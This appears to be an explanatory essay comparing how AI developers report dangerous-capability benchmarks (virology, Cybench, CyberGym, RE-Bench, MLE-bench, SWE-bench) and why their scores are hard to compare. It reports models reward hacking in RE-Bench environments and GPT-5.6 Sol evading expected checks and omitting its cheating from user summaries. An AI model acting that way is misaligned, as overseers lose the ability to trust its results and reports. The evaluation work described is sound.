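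GPT-5.2 also scored 44.7% on the new protocol questions, slightly higher than the score OpenAI reported for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol on the older, supposedly easier ones. Working as an agent in the rerun may have helped GPT-5.2, but the result is another hint that OpenAI grades its version of the test strictly.

Refusals by both the judge and the tested model affected the rerun's scores. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not mark 9 of the 168 literature answers, and Inspect Evals left these out. Counting them all as wrong would lower GPT-5.2's score from 79.9% to 75.6%, and counting them all as right would raise it to 81.0%. GPT-5.2 itself declined about 40% of the 14 cloning tasks on biosecurity grounds. It got four right, for a score of 28.6%. Counting only the tasks it attempted, its score would be 44% if it refused five and 50% if it refused six. The refused tasks may be the most informative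 ones for judging danger, so a developer using the cloning tasks for that purpose would have to run them with the model's safeguards off.

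## Cybench and the cyber benchmarks that followed it

Hacking exercises are easier to mark than open questions about laboratory protocols, because software only has to check whether the model found a secret string. Cybench scores are still hard to compare, because developers have left out tasks and counted attempts differently, and Anthropic discovered it had been marking some correct answers as wrong.

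### How a Cybench task works

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which security professionals use for training and competitions. The player has to find a weakness in a program, website or encrypted file and use it to obtain a secret string, the flag. Zhang and colleagues took the tasks from four competitions: HackTheBox, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and a few miscellaneous skills.

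Each task has a description, some files and an answer, called the flag. The model works on a Linux computer, where it runs commands and reads the output, and some tasks add a separate server for it to attack. It scores 1 if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in a command's output, and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues wrote a solution script for every task and run the scripts automatically to confirm that the tasks can be solved. Cybench is therefore less likely than most benchmarks to contain impossible tasks, as long as the tester's computers run them properly.

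When Cybench came out, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute already had professional-level hacking exercises, but outsiders couldn't run them. Cybench was meant partly to give everyone the same tasks.

### Difficulty and hints

Zhang and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. This improves on the points used by other benchmarks, which organisers assign before anyone has tried the task. But most competitors would need longer than the first team. The time also depends on who entered, and it may overstate the difficulty of a task that strong teams left until late. Anthropic's difficulty scale for its own hacking tests gives very rough estimates of how long one person would take.

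In 2024, first solve time predicted very well which tasks models could solve. Without hints, at least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and no model solved any of the others. That was probably 8 tasks out of 11. If so, every model failed the other 32 of the 40 tasks, so those tasks could not show which model was better.

A tester can run Cybench in two modes. In the unguided mode, the model gets the whole task without hints, and Zhang and colleagues allowed it 15 steps. In the subtask mode, the model answers a series of questions that lead towards the flag, with five steps and one submission for each. The tester can score only the last question, which asks for the flag, or give partial credit for the whole series. The makers' leaderboard has a separate column for each of these measures.

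The three best models of 2024 each led on one measure:

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag found without hints, one attempt | 17.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Flag found with hints, one attempt | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10.0% |
| Partial credit with hints, one attempt | 43.9% | 28.7% | 46.8% |
| Flag found without hints, best of three attempts | 17.5% | 17.5% | Not run |
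| Flag found with hints, best of three attempts | 17.5% | 22.5% | Not run |

These differences are tiny. One task is worth 2.5 points, so when neither model had hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o was two tasks, and it disappeared when both models had three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one task fewer with hints than without. Chance could easily explain that, although the limit of five steps per question may also have contributed.

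Averaging the three single-attempt measures gives 25.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.3% for o1-preview. The item-level averages mentioned earlier are nearly the same, at 25.7% and 22.3%, so they probably also mix solved tasks with partial credit.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

By 2026, Anthropic's best models were solving nearly every Cybench task they attempted. Anthropic included the benchmark specifically to make its models easier to compare with other companies' models. But it ran only 37 of the 40 tasks on Claude Opus 4.6, because of technical and time constraints, and only 35 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected partners.

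As with CVE-Bench, a score on part of the tasks limits the possible scores on the full set. Opus 4.6 solved 93% of 37 tasks on average, or about 34.4 tasks. If it failed all three missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 34.4 out of 40, or 86.0%. If it always solved them, the score would be 37.4 out of 40, or 93.5%. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to each result.

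| Model | Tester and harness | Tasks run | Attempts per task | Measure | Score | Possible score on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues, standard harness | 40 | 1 | Unguided success | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Grok 4 | xAI, Inspect | 40 | Not stated | Unguided success | 43% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, terminal and code editor | 37 | Probably 30 | Average pass@1 | 60% | 55.5% to 63.0% |
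| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic, terminal and code editor | 37 | Probably 30 | Average pass@1 | 79% | 73.1% to 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, probably the same | 37 | 30 | Average pass@1 | 90% | 83.3% to 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, terminal and code editor | 37 | 30 | Average pass@1 | 93% | 86.0% to 93.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, terminal and code editor | 37 | 30 | Pass@30 | 100% | 92.5% to 100% |
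| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, with a tool for thinking between steps | 35 | 10 | Average pass@1 | 100% | 87.5% to 100% |

Leaving out three of the 40 tasks makes the possible range for the full score 7.5 points wide, and leaving out five makes it 12.5 points wide. A model with a perfect score on 35 tasks could therefore score lower on all 40 than Opus 4.6 would. The true scores are probably not at the extremes of these ranges, because Anthropic left tasks out for practical reasons, but tasks that are hard to set up might also be unusually hard to solve.

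TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% on Cybench, five points below Anthropic's 60%. The three tasks that Anthropic left out could explain the gap, since counting them as failures would lower Anthropic's figure to 55.5%. A different harness or number of attempts could also explain it.

Missing tasks and chance cannot fully explain some of the differences in the table. Grok 4.20 scored 53% in April 2026, at least 33 points below what Opus 4.6 would have scored on the full set two months earlier. This supports xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the frontier in hacking, though part of the gap may come from the harness.

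### What 100% meant for Claude Opus 4.6

Secondary accounts disagree about whether Opus 4.6 reached 100% on single attempts or only when given 30 attempts. The website AI World reports roughly 100% at pass@30. A third-party transcription of a later Anthropic chart lists 100% at pass@1, with 30 attempts per task.

In the model's own card, from February 2026, Anthropic originally reported an average pass@1 of 93% and said that the model reached 100% "with 30 trials". So 93% of attempts succeeded on average, and the model solved each of the 37 tasks at least once. AI World's description is correct for that card.

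The other figure comes from the Mythos Preview card in April, where Anthropic published new scores for three older models. Anthropic warns that these may not match its earlier figures because it had found grading errors that marked successful submissions as incorrect. It had also dropped two more tasks. If the 35 remaining tasks were all among the original 37, it is possible to work out how much of each increase could have come from the smaller set:

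| Model | February, 37 tasks | April, 35 tasks | Highest score that dropping two tasks could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79% | 89% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 98.3% |

I calculated the last column by assuming that the model always failed the two dropped tasks. Even on that assumption, dropping them explains less than half of the rise for Opus 4.5. The grading errors are the obvious cause of the rest, and Anthropic may also have rerun the models with different settings.

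The correction raised Opus 4.5's score by ten points without any change to the model. That is more than three times the difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in February, the kind of gap that readers might want to interpret. The correction also shows that automatic marking can be wrong even when the answer is a fixed string.

### How much of the rise is memorisation

Cybench's tasks are old enough for recent models to have trained on the solutions. Competition organisers published detailed write-ups, and Zhang and colleagues released their code, including the solution scripts, in 2024. Anthropic says the training data for Claude Opus 4.6 includes public internet material up to May 2025.

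Memorisation has distorted results of this kind before. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar benchmark, built from a student competition at New York University, on which a Claude 3 model beat the median human score in the 2022 finals. The same model scored no points in the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended.

But memorisation can't explain all of the progress on Cybench, because Claude models also became much better at finding previously unreported flaws in real software during the same period. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested Opus 4.6 for a week, the testing uncovered new vulnerabilities in open-source and commercial programs. Even so, the 93% may well overstate the model's success rate on unfamiliar exercises.

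### Developers' own hacking tests

Most developers have relied at least partly on tests that other companies can't run. OpenAI used its in-house exercises instead of Cybench for GPT-5.6. TakeOverBench considered alternatives including Meta's CyberSecEval and "GDM CTFs", presumably from Google DeepMind. It chose Cybench partly because its makers had an active leaderboard that included current models, an advantage that private tests lack.

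Anthropic has used Cybench alongside private exercises. For Claude 4, the security company Irregular ran 48 challenges, and its *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Claude Opus 4 solved 31 (65%) and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 25 (52%). TakeOverBench lists the same models at 38% and 35% on Cybench. Both tests consist of capture-the-flag challenges, but the percentages depend heavily on which challenges each test includes.

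In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic pools Cybench with its private exercises and groups the results by skill. The model solved every task in web security, reverse engineering and network attacks, 16 of 18 in cryptography, and 5 of 7 in exploitation. Since it solved every Cybench task at least once, the four failures must come from the private exercises. Anthropic reports the same five totals for the weaker Sonnet 4.6, so the pooled results don't distinguish the two models either.

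The pooled totals are also hard to interpret because the card's task counts don't agree. Anthropic describes 22 cryptography tasks but scores the model out of 18, and describes four network tasks but scores it out of five. The counts differ for web security, exploitation and reverse engineering too. Some tasks may have failed to run, but that wouldn't explain the extra network task.

Government institutes have also moved beyond public exercises. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 hundreds of challenges, and its analyses used tens of millions of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute, which also assessed Opus 4.6 before release, has built progressively harder tests since 2023. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement in capture-the-flag exercises and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

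Simulated attacks address the most serious limitation of Cybench, which is that each exercise usually tests a single skill, whereas an attacker may have to combine several. Zhang and colleagues concede this, but argue that well-chosen exercises are good proxies for real hacking. According to Anthropic, an outside tester found that Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but that it failed on another simulation, of industrial control systems. A model with a perfect Cybench score can therefore still fail at a longer operation, even on simulated networks that lack many of the defences of real ones.

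### CyberGym

CyberGym is much larger than Cybench and asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source programs, given a general description of each. The website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,507 tasks across 188 projects, drawn from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically searches open-source software for bugs.

Anthropic ran each of the 1,507 tasks once. Mythos Preview solved 83%, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 65%. For scores near 80%, a gap between two models is unlikely to be due to chance once it reaches about 2.9 points on this many independent tasks, compared with 17.5 points on Cybench.

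The tasks are not fully independent, however, because each project supplies about eight on average, and a model that understands one program's code may do well on all the tasks that involve it. If every project supplied the same number of tasks, and a model always solved either all or none of a project's tasks, the required gap would be about 8 points. The real requirement is somewhere between that and the figure for independent tasks. Mythos Preview's 16-point lead over Opus 4.6 is convincing in either case, but the two-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 is not.

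Some published CyberGym results use only 300 tasks. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the best earlier result was GPT-5's 22.0%, from the paper that introduced the benchmark, and rightly warns against comparing it directly with Mythos Preview's 83%. GPT-5 solved 66 of 300 tasks. Its score on the full set could in principle be anywhere from 4% to 84%, because results for the other 1,207 tasks are missing.

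That range is far too wide if the 300 tasks were a random sample. GPT-5's score on the full set would then probably be within about five points of 22%. The smaller set would explain little of the gap to Mythos Preview, most of which would have to come from better models and different harnesses. So how a tester chooses a subset can matter more than its size.

Contamination is still a problem with CyberGym. Its vulnerabilities were already known when the benchmark came out, so later models may have trained on the reports or the fixes.

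### Copying rivals' scores

The CyberGym chart in xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 combines xAI's own measurements with figures from other companies:

| Model and reasoning setting | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.6, high | 79.7% |
| Grok 4.5, high | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 78.1% |

xAI tested its models in Grok Build with their safeguards off. It says that it took the other models' results from their developers' system cards where they were available.

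There are good reasons for a developer to use rivals' published scores instead of rerunning the tests on their models. Outsiders normally can't switch off a rival's safeguards, so a rerun might measure how often the model refuses instead of how well it hacks. Each developer also knows how to get good results from its own model. Comparing a new model with the best results rivals got from theirs is a reasonable way to judge whether it exceeds what already exists.

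xAI's chart is much less suitable for ranking models. Its scores come from at least two companies' harnesses, and the models used different reasoning settings. xAI doesn't say how many tasks or attempts its own scores are based on, or why it left out Mythos Preview, whose 83% would have come second.

xAI may have run the 300-task version, but the evidence is weak. Its scores of 79.7% and 79.0% correspond to 239 and 237 tasks out of 300, while none of the three copied scores corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 300. Two arbitrary percentages would both match about 9% of the time, so this could easily be a coincidence.

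The lead needed to rule out chance depends on how many tasks each company ran. If every task is independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would need to lead Grok 4.6 by about 2.8 points if both companies ran all 1,507 tasks, or by about 4.9 points if OpenAI ran all of them and xAI ran 300. Its actual lead of 3.9 points is large enough only in the first case. Grok 4.6's lead of 1.6 points over Claude Opus 4.8 is too small in both cases.

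Copied scores can also become outdated. A company that took Opus 4.5's Cybench score from the Opus 4.6 card in February would have shown it at 79%, ten points below the figure Anthropic published two months later. xAI corrected results on four tests five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card. One was HackerBench, its in-house hacking suite, which xAI runs with safeguards on to see which requests the model refuses.

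A developer could make these charts more informative by running rivals' models itself and printing the rerun scores beside the copied ones. Readers could then tell from a large gap that refusals or the harness were affecting the result.

### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

CyberGym mainly measures whether a model can trigger a known flaw, but an attacker also has to exploit it. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could do this in an older version of Firefox. It gave the model five attempts at each of 50 groups of known crashes, for a total of 250. The model earned half credit for partial control of the program and full credit for running its own code.

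Almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs, so the 250 attempts provided much less evidence than 250 independent ones would have. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the score of a weaker model, Sonnet 4.6, went up. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had been recognising the two most promising bugs but failing to exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once they were gone.

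ExploitBench and ExploitGym also test exploitation. OpenAI and Anthropic both report them, so they could become the next shared hacking tests. But xAI's August card includes neither, so they are not yet as common as CyberGym, for which xAI listed scores from three companies' models.

CyberGym may not keep that position for long. The five models in xAI's chart are within 5.5 points of one another, and the best solved more than four fifths of the tasks. ExploitBench and ExploitGym will be useful replacements only if developers count results in the same way. OpenAI's ExploitBench scores combine five attempts, so a company that reported the average single attempt would get a lower score for an equally capable model.

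## RE-Bench and machine-learning engineering tasks

METR's RE-Bench, the Research Engineering Benchmark, consists of open-ended tasks such as speeding up a training script. Unlike a hacking exercise, which ends when the model finds the flag, these tasks always leave room to try for a better result. A score measures how good a solution is, and a model can score higher than the human solution that METR uses as a reference. Testers must decide how to turn a result into a number and how to spend the time they allow, and both choices can change who scores higher.

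### How RE-Bench works

RE-Bench has seven tasks, which METR calls environments. One is to cut the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. Others involve fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to answer questions, and building a harness that solves programming-contest problems in Rust. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of tests in this field, reports that 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts, or about ten per environment.

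The experts had to get the highest score they could within the time limit, and they could use AI tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reuses these results, notes that the tools may have raised the human scores. People with AI tools are the right comparison for some safety purposes. For example, the threshold for automating AI research in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) compares a model's cost with that of people who use such tools. But the tools of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so experts would probably score higher if METR repeated the study.

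Each environment has its own unit, such as seconds, so METR puts the results on a common scale. The solution that everyone starts from scores 0 and the human-written reference solution scores 1:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the figures for one environment, called Optimize LLM Foundry. The fine-tuning script takes 300 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution, and Gemini got it down to 47 seconds. Gemini saved 253 seconds and the reference solution saved 206, so the normalised score is 253/206, or 1.23. Other reasonable ways of scoring the same result give different numbers:

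| Scoring method | Reference, 94 seconds | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench formula applied to seconds | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| RE-Bench formula applied to the logarithm of seconds | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Speed relative to the reference | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Share of the starting time removed | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The logarithm gives equal credit for every halving of the time, which makes sense because each halving tends to be harder than the last. Google DeepMind does not say which scoring function it used, but describes Gemini's score on this task as double the human baseline. This probably means that Gemini's script ran twice as fast as the reference. It can't be a normalised score in plain seconds, because a script that took no time would score only 1.46. On the logarithmic scale, a score of 2 would require about 29 seconds.

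The choice also affects the average over all tasks. If five tasks are weighted equally, changing this score from 1.23 to 2 would raise the average by 0.15.

### Two hours, eight hours and 32 hours

Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that how people and agents compare depends on the time budget. In METR's 2024 results, agents were ahead when each side had two hours, but people were narrowly ahead at eight hours and well ahead at 32. Those agents are now long out of date. By August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had nearly matched the reference solutions on a 32-hour budget, though Google DeepMind said it still lagged behind human performance overall.

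Nobody in METR's study worked on a task for 32 hours. The human figure is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. Agents usually split the time even further, into short attempts of which only the best counts. This can change the result a great deal, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a good solution scores 1.2 and a poor one 0.3, and that the chance of finding a good one depends on the length of the attempt:

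| Use of the 32 hours | Agent's chance per attempt | Agent's expected best score | Person's chance per attempt | Person's expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 32 hours | 20% | 0.48 | 70% | 0.93 |
| Four attempts of 8 hours | 15% | 0.73 | 25% | 0.92 |
| Sixteen attempts of 2 hours | 10% | 1.03 | 1% | 0.43 |

This agent either finds a good approach early or gets stuck, so it does best with many fresh starts. The person needs longer to finish anything useful, so short attempts waste time. The agent appears slightly better when it makes sixteen short attempts and the person makes four longer ones, but the person scores almost twice as high when each makes one long attempt.

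People usually defend splitting by arguing that an employer cares about the best result from 32 hours of work, so each worker should use the time in whatever way suits them. This seems fair, but METR tried only one way of dividing the time for people, which was four independent attempts by different people. An expert who came back for a second day would remember what had failed on the first, so the human figure may be too low for tasks where experience builds up. It may be too high for tasks where talent matters most, because the best of the four attempts tends to come from the most talented person.

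Keeping the best attempt is realistic only if the worker can tell which one was best. In most RE-Bench environments, people and agents can see their scores as they work, so an agent could make sixteen attempts and hand in the best one without any help. The Scaling Law Experiment environment hides the score, so Google DeepMind uses the average of all attempts for that task instead of the maximum, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). For the invented agent above, averaging would lower the score from 1.03 to 0.39.

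Visible scores also make cheating easier. Other models had engaged in reward hacking in RE-Bench environments, meaning they got high scores without doing the intended task, so Google DeepMind checked transcripts from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for it. It found no invalid results, and several of the high scores came from creative solutions.

Cheating may be harder to detect in later models. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports that Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected, and that it often left the cheating out of its summary for the user. Best-of-16 scoring is especially vulnerable to undetected cheating. If each attempt has a 5% chance of cheating without detection, there is a 56% chance that at least one of the sixteen will, and that attempt may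 well set the score.

### Google DeepMind's results

Google DeepMind has made the most use of RE-Bench. It runs five of the seven environments, omitting the GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they need internet access, which the company did not want to allow for security reasons. It uses METR's harness with minimal changes.

| Model | Date of results | Average score | Runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 0.96 | At least 20 |
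| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1.04 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Deep Think mode | February 2026 | 1.27 | Not stated |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the 32-hour budget consisted of 16 two-hour attempts. Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew 16 runs at random, and recorded the highest score in each draw. If the same run can appear more than once in a draw, as is normal in this method, about half of the draws contain the single best run. The 95% interval for a task then stretches from the fifth-best of the 24 runs to the best, so the other 19 runs hardly affect the published score.

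These intervals account for random variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks, which is the bigger problem with only five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average was 0.23 higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. This would support the conclusion that it is better at research engineering in general only if the five gains were fairly even, with a standard deviation below about 0.19. Earlier gains were uneven, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the other three.

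Part of the gain may also come from extra computing, because Deep Think mode explores several ideas in parallel and a time limit does not restrict how much computing the model uses per hour. Google DeepMind found that, after accounting for cost, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse on its hacking tests with Deep Think than without it. The company does not report a similar comparison for RE-Bench.

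Google DeepMind concluded each time that the model was below its alert threshold for AI research, but it does not give the threshold as a number, so readers cannot check how close 1.27 is to it. Under the company's November 2025 definition, a model reaches the most relevant capability level if it can fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a comparable cost. The threshold could reasonably be well above 1, since matching a reference solution on five short tasks is much easier than replacing a team.

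The company's reasoning also depends on scores staying low. It argues that RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does badly on it is unlikely to speed up AI development much. That argument doesn't apply to a model whose average score is above that of the human reference solutions. Such a score doesn't show that the model can automate research either, since the tasks, as Google DeepMind notes, need less context and preparation than real projects. By early 2026, RE-Bench alone therefore couldn't determine whether a model posed the danger.

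### MLE-bench and OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI has relied on MLE-bench, which it published in 2024, and on internal tests. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. An agent receives a competition's description and data, trains its own models and submits predictions. A program scores the predictions against hidden test data and checks whether the score would have won a medal in the original competition.

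The medals make the results easy to understand, but they only approximate how an agent compares with the human competitors. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that many of the hidden test sets are portions of the original training data, so the agent and the humans were not tested on exactly the same data.

The number of attempts matters here too. With a 24-hour limit and one A10 GPU, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it did so at least once in 34.1% of competitions. If it had had the same chance in every competition, that figure would have been 77%. The much smaller rise means that o1-preview kept reaching medal level in the same competitions and had little chance in most of the others.

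Researchers still use the benchmark, but not always in the same form. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports the average of three runs on a version called MLE-Bench Lite. The runs had the same 24-hour limit but used an H20 GPU. Chips differ in speed and memory, so an agent may be able to train more or larger models in 24 hours on one chip than on another.

OpenAI made bigger changes for GPT-5.6. MLE-Bench Revised has 72 problems, including the most informative ones from the original and new ones from 2025 and 2026. It replaces medals with percentiles, which OpenAI computes by using a harness with extra compute to produce a range of good solutions, then ranking each model's ordinary solution against them. This keeps the test informative when models would win medals easily, but scores now depend on a set of AI solutions that OpenAI generated. Another company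 would need those solutions to compute a comparable score. If OpenAI regenerated them with a stronger model, the same work would get a lower score.

The rest of the suite in the GPT-5.6 card is a mixture of private and public material:

| Test | Task | Limits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Diagnose 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took its researchers hours to days | Not stated | Not stated |
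| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | Not stated | Depends on correctness and speed |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model to a target quality as fast as possible | One H100 GPU | Share of the starting time removed |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a given benchmark | One H100 GPU, five hours | 0 for the original model, 1 for a reference version trained to follow instructions |

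The scores in the last two rows resemble RE-Bench's because all three measure improvement over a baseline, but their scales differ. The best human solution to NanoGPT scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. A solution twice as fast as the best human one would score only 86%, and no solution could reach 100%. RE-Bench would give the best human solution a score of 1 if METR used that solution as the reference, and faster solutions could score above 1.

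PostTrainBench Lite caps each result at 1, so an agent that far surpasses the reference version on half the tasks and achieves nothing on the others scores 50%, the same as an agent that gets halfway to the reference on every task. An AI judge also looks for cheating, such as training on the test data, and gives a score of zero when it finds any. RE-Bench's formula has no such penalty, so the tester has to find and remove invalid runs separately.

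OpenAI changed the suite partly because models were close to saturating one older test, Monorepo-Bench, and because OpenAI found that another included problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. Replacing these tests was sensible, but it made results harder to compare with those in earlier cards.

OpenAI reports that Sol outperformed GPT-5.5 in debugging, small-scale training and the post-training tasks. It says the training task is too small to show whether a model could design and run a full-scale training project. OpenAI compares Sol only with its own models, so these results can't establish whether Sol is better than Claude or Gemini at AI research. METR assessed Sol and judged that it would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test results and on incidents OpenAI had shared, because frequent cheating had made METR's time-horizon score for Sol unreliable.

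### Rival models on xAI's internal tests

All three AI-research tests in xAI's card for Grok 4.6 are internal, but xAI also ran them on other companies' models. The MTS Eval consists of everyday model-development work. InferenceEval involves changing the software that runs xAI's models for users. KernelBenchInternal, which xAI based on a public benchmark, involves writing faster GPU code.

| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
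|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS Eval | 61.1% | 57.1% | 52.6% | 55.8% | 52.1% | 46.4% |
| InferenceEval | 46.9% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 38.9% |
| KernelBenchInternal v1.1 | 37.2% | 29.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 34.4% | 34.0% |

This is better evidence about how models compare than scores copied from several cards, but it is still weak evidence that Grok 4.6 is the best at AI research. xAI reports results for only 29 MTS Eval tasks. If every task were pass-or-fail, two scores near 55% would have to differ by about 26 points for a reader without item-level results to tell the models apart. Partial credit would lower that figure, but probably not to the five points that separate Grok 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8.

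Refusals also affect the MTS scores. Sol refused two of the 29 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one, and xAI left these out. If xAI had counted them as failures, Sol's score would have fallen from 52.1% to about 48.5%. Leaving them out measures ability better, as long as the refused tasks were not unusually hard.

Grok 4.6 came first on the two tests that xAI built from its own work and fourth on the one it modelled on a public benchmark, where the open model Kimi K3 also beat it. Grok may have an advantage on tasks that resemble xAI's code and working habits, particularly in Grok Build, but with three tests and mostly small gaps, the pattern could easily be chance. Training on similar tasks doesn't guarantee a lead. xAI trained Grok 4.6 in environments built for optimising GPU code, and Claude Opus 5 still beat it by 11 points on the GPU code test.

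xAI also describes a trial on real work. It gave an earlier version of Grok 4.6 five hours to speed up the software that serves Grok's own answers. The model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, of which three are now in use. Together they increased the speed of processing prompts by 3.1% and of generating text by 1.5%. Several other changes had passed small speed tests but made no difference to the whole system. Benchmarks that time one isolated piece of code, as RE-Bench's optimisation tasks do, could overstate a model's usefulness in the same way.

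### Whether AI research has a shared yardstick

Unlike virology troubleshooting and hacking, AI research has no benchmark that the developers share. Google DeepMind reports RE-Bench, OpenAI reports its revised MLE-bench and several tests of its own, and xAI reports only internal tests. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.5 on two in-house suites. The closest overlap is in writing fast GPU code, which OpenAI and xAI both test, but OpenAI's tasks are for its own hardware and xAI's are for the chips it uses in training.

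There are many public alternatives. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compares its own test with 14 others, including RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PostTrainBench. AIRS-Bench has 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. Agents get no starting code and have 24 hours on one GPU. The weakest valid solution scores 0 and the best published human result scores 1. Agents beat the human result on four tasks and fell short on the other 16, but the models tested, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, were well behind the frontier by then. None of the cards from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or xAI described above reports AIRS-Bench.

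PostTrainBench has a better chance of becoming a shared test, since OpenAI already reports a version of it and the task resembles real work at AI companies. But OpenAI changed the test. Lupidi and colleagues describe a test with four models and five benchmarks, or 20 combinations, whereas OpenAI ran 12 combinations and cut the time limit from ten hours to five. Readers therefore could not compare OpenAI's score with another company's score on the full test.

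Cost is another obstacle. Google DeepMind's 24 runs of five tasks add up to 240 hours of agent time for one model, and Lupidi and colleagues warn that long runs are so expensive that it is hard to do enough of them for reliable statistics. Extra runs can't make up for having few tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.3, their averages must differ by about 0.37 on Google DeepMind's five tasks before a reader can conclude that one model is better at such work in general. With all seven RE-Bench tasks, the required difference would be 0.28, and with 20 tasks it would be 0.14.

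## SWE-bench Verified and the audit of its tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so it largely avoids RE-Bench's problem of having too few. Its main weakness is the quality of those tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 82 of them, and signs that models had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI, which had released the test 18 months earlier, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same.

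### From a bug report to a graded task

Each task is based on an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The original SWE-bench collected issues from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It kept an issue only if the project had since accepted a fix that came with new or changed tests. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

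The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the model has fixed the problem. The second set already passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

Most of the benchmark's problems come from these tests. A project's developers wrote them to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that works equally well. In its 2024 screening, OpenAI had three developers review each task to remove those with such tests, or with tests that fail for unrelated reasons, such as the wrong version of Python.

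*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, found that most of the 500 remaining tasks are small repairs. The 2024 reviewers estimated that 39% of them would take an engineer who knew the code less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from one project, Django, a web framework, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. A high score therefore shows that a model can make small repairs to old, well-known Python software, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform on a company's private code. Because so many tasks come from one project, the error in a score is also probably larger than it would be for 500 independent tasks.

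### A product score and a safety test

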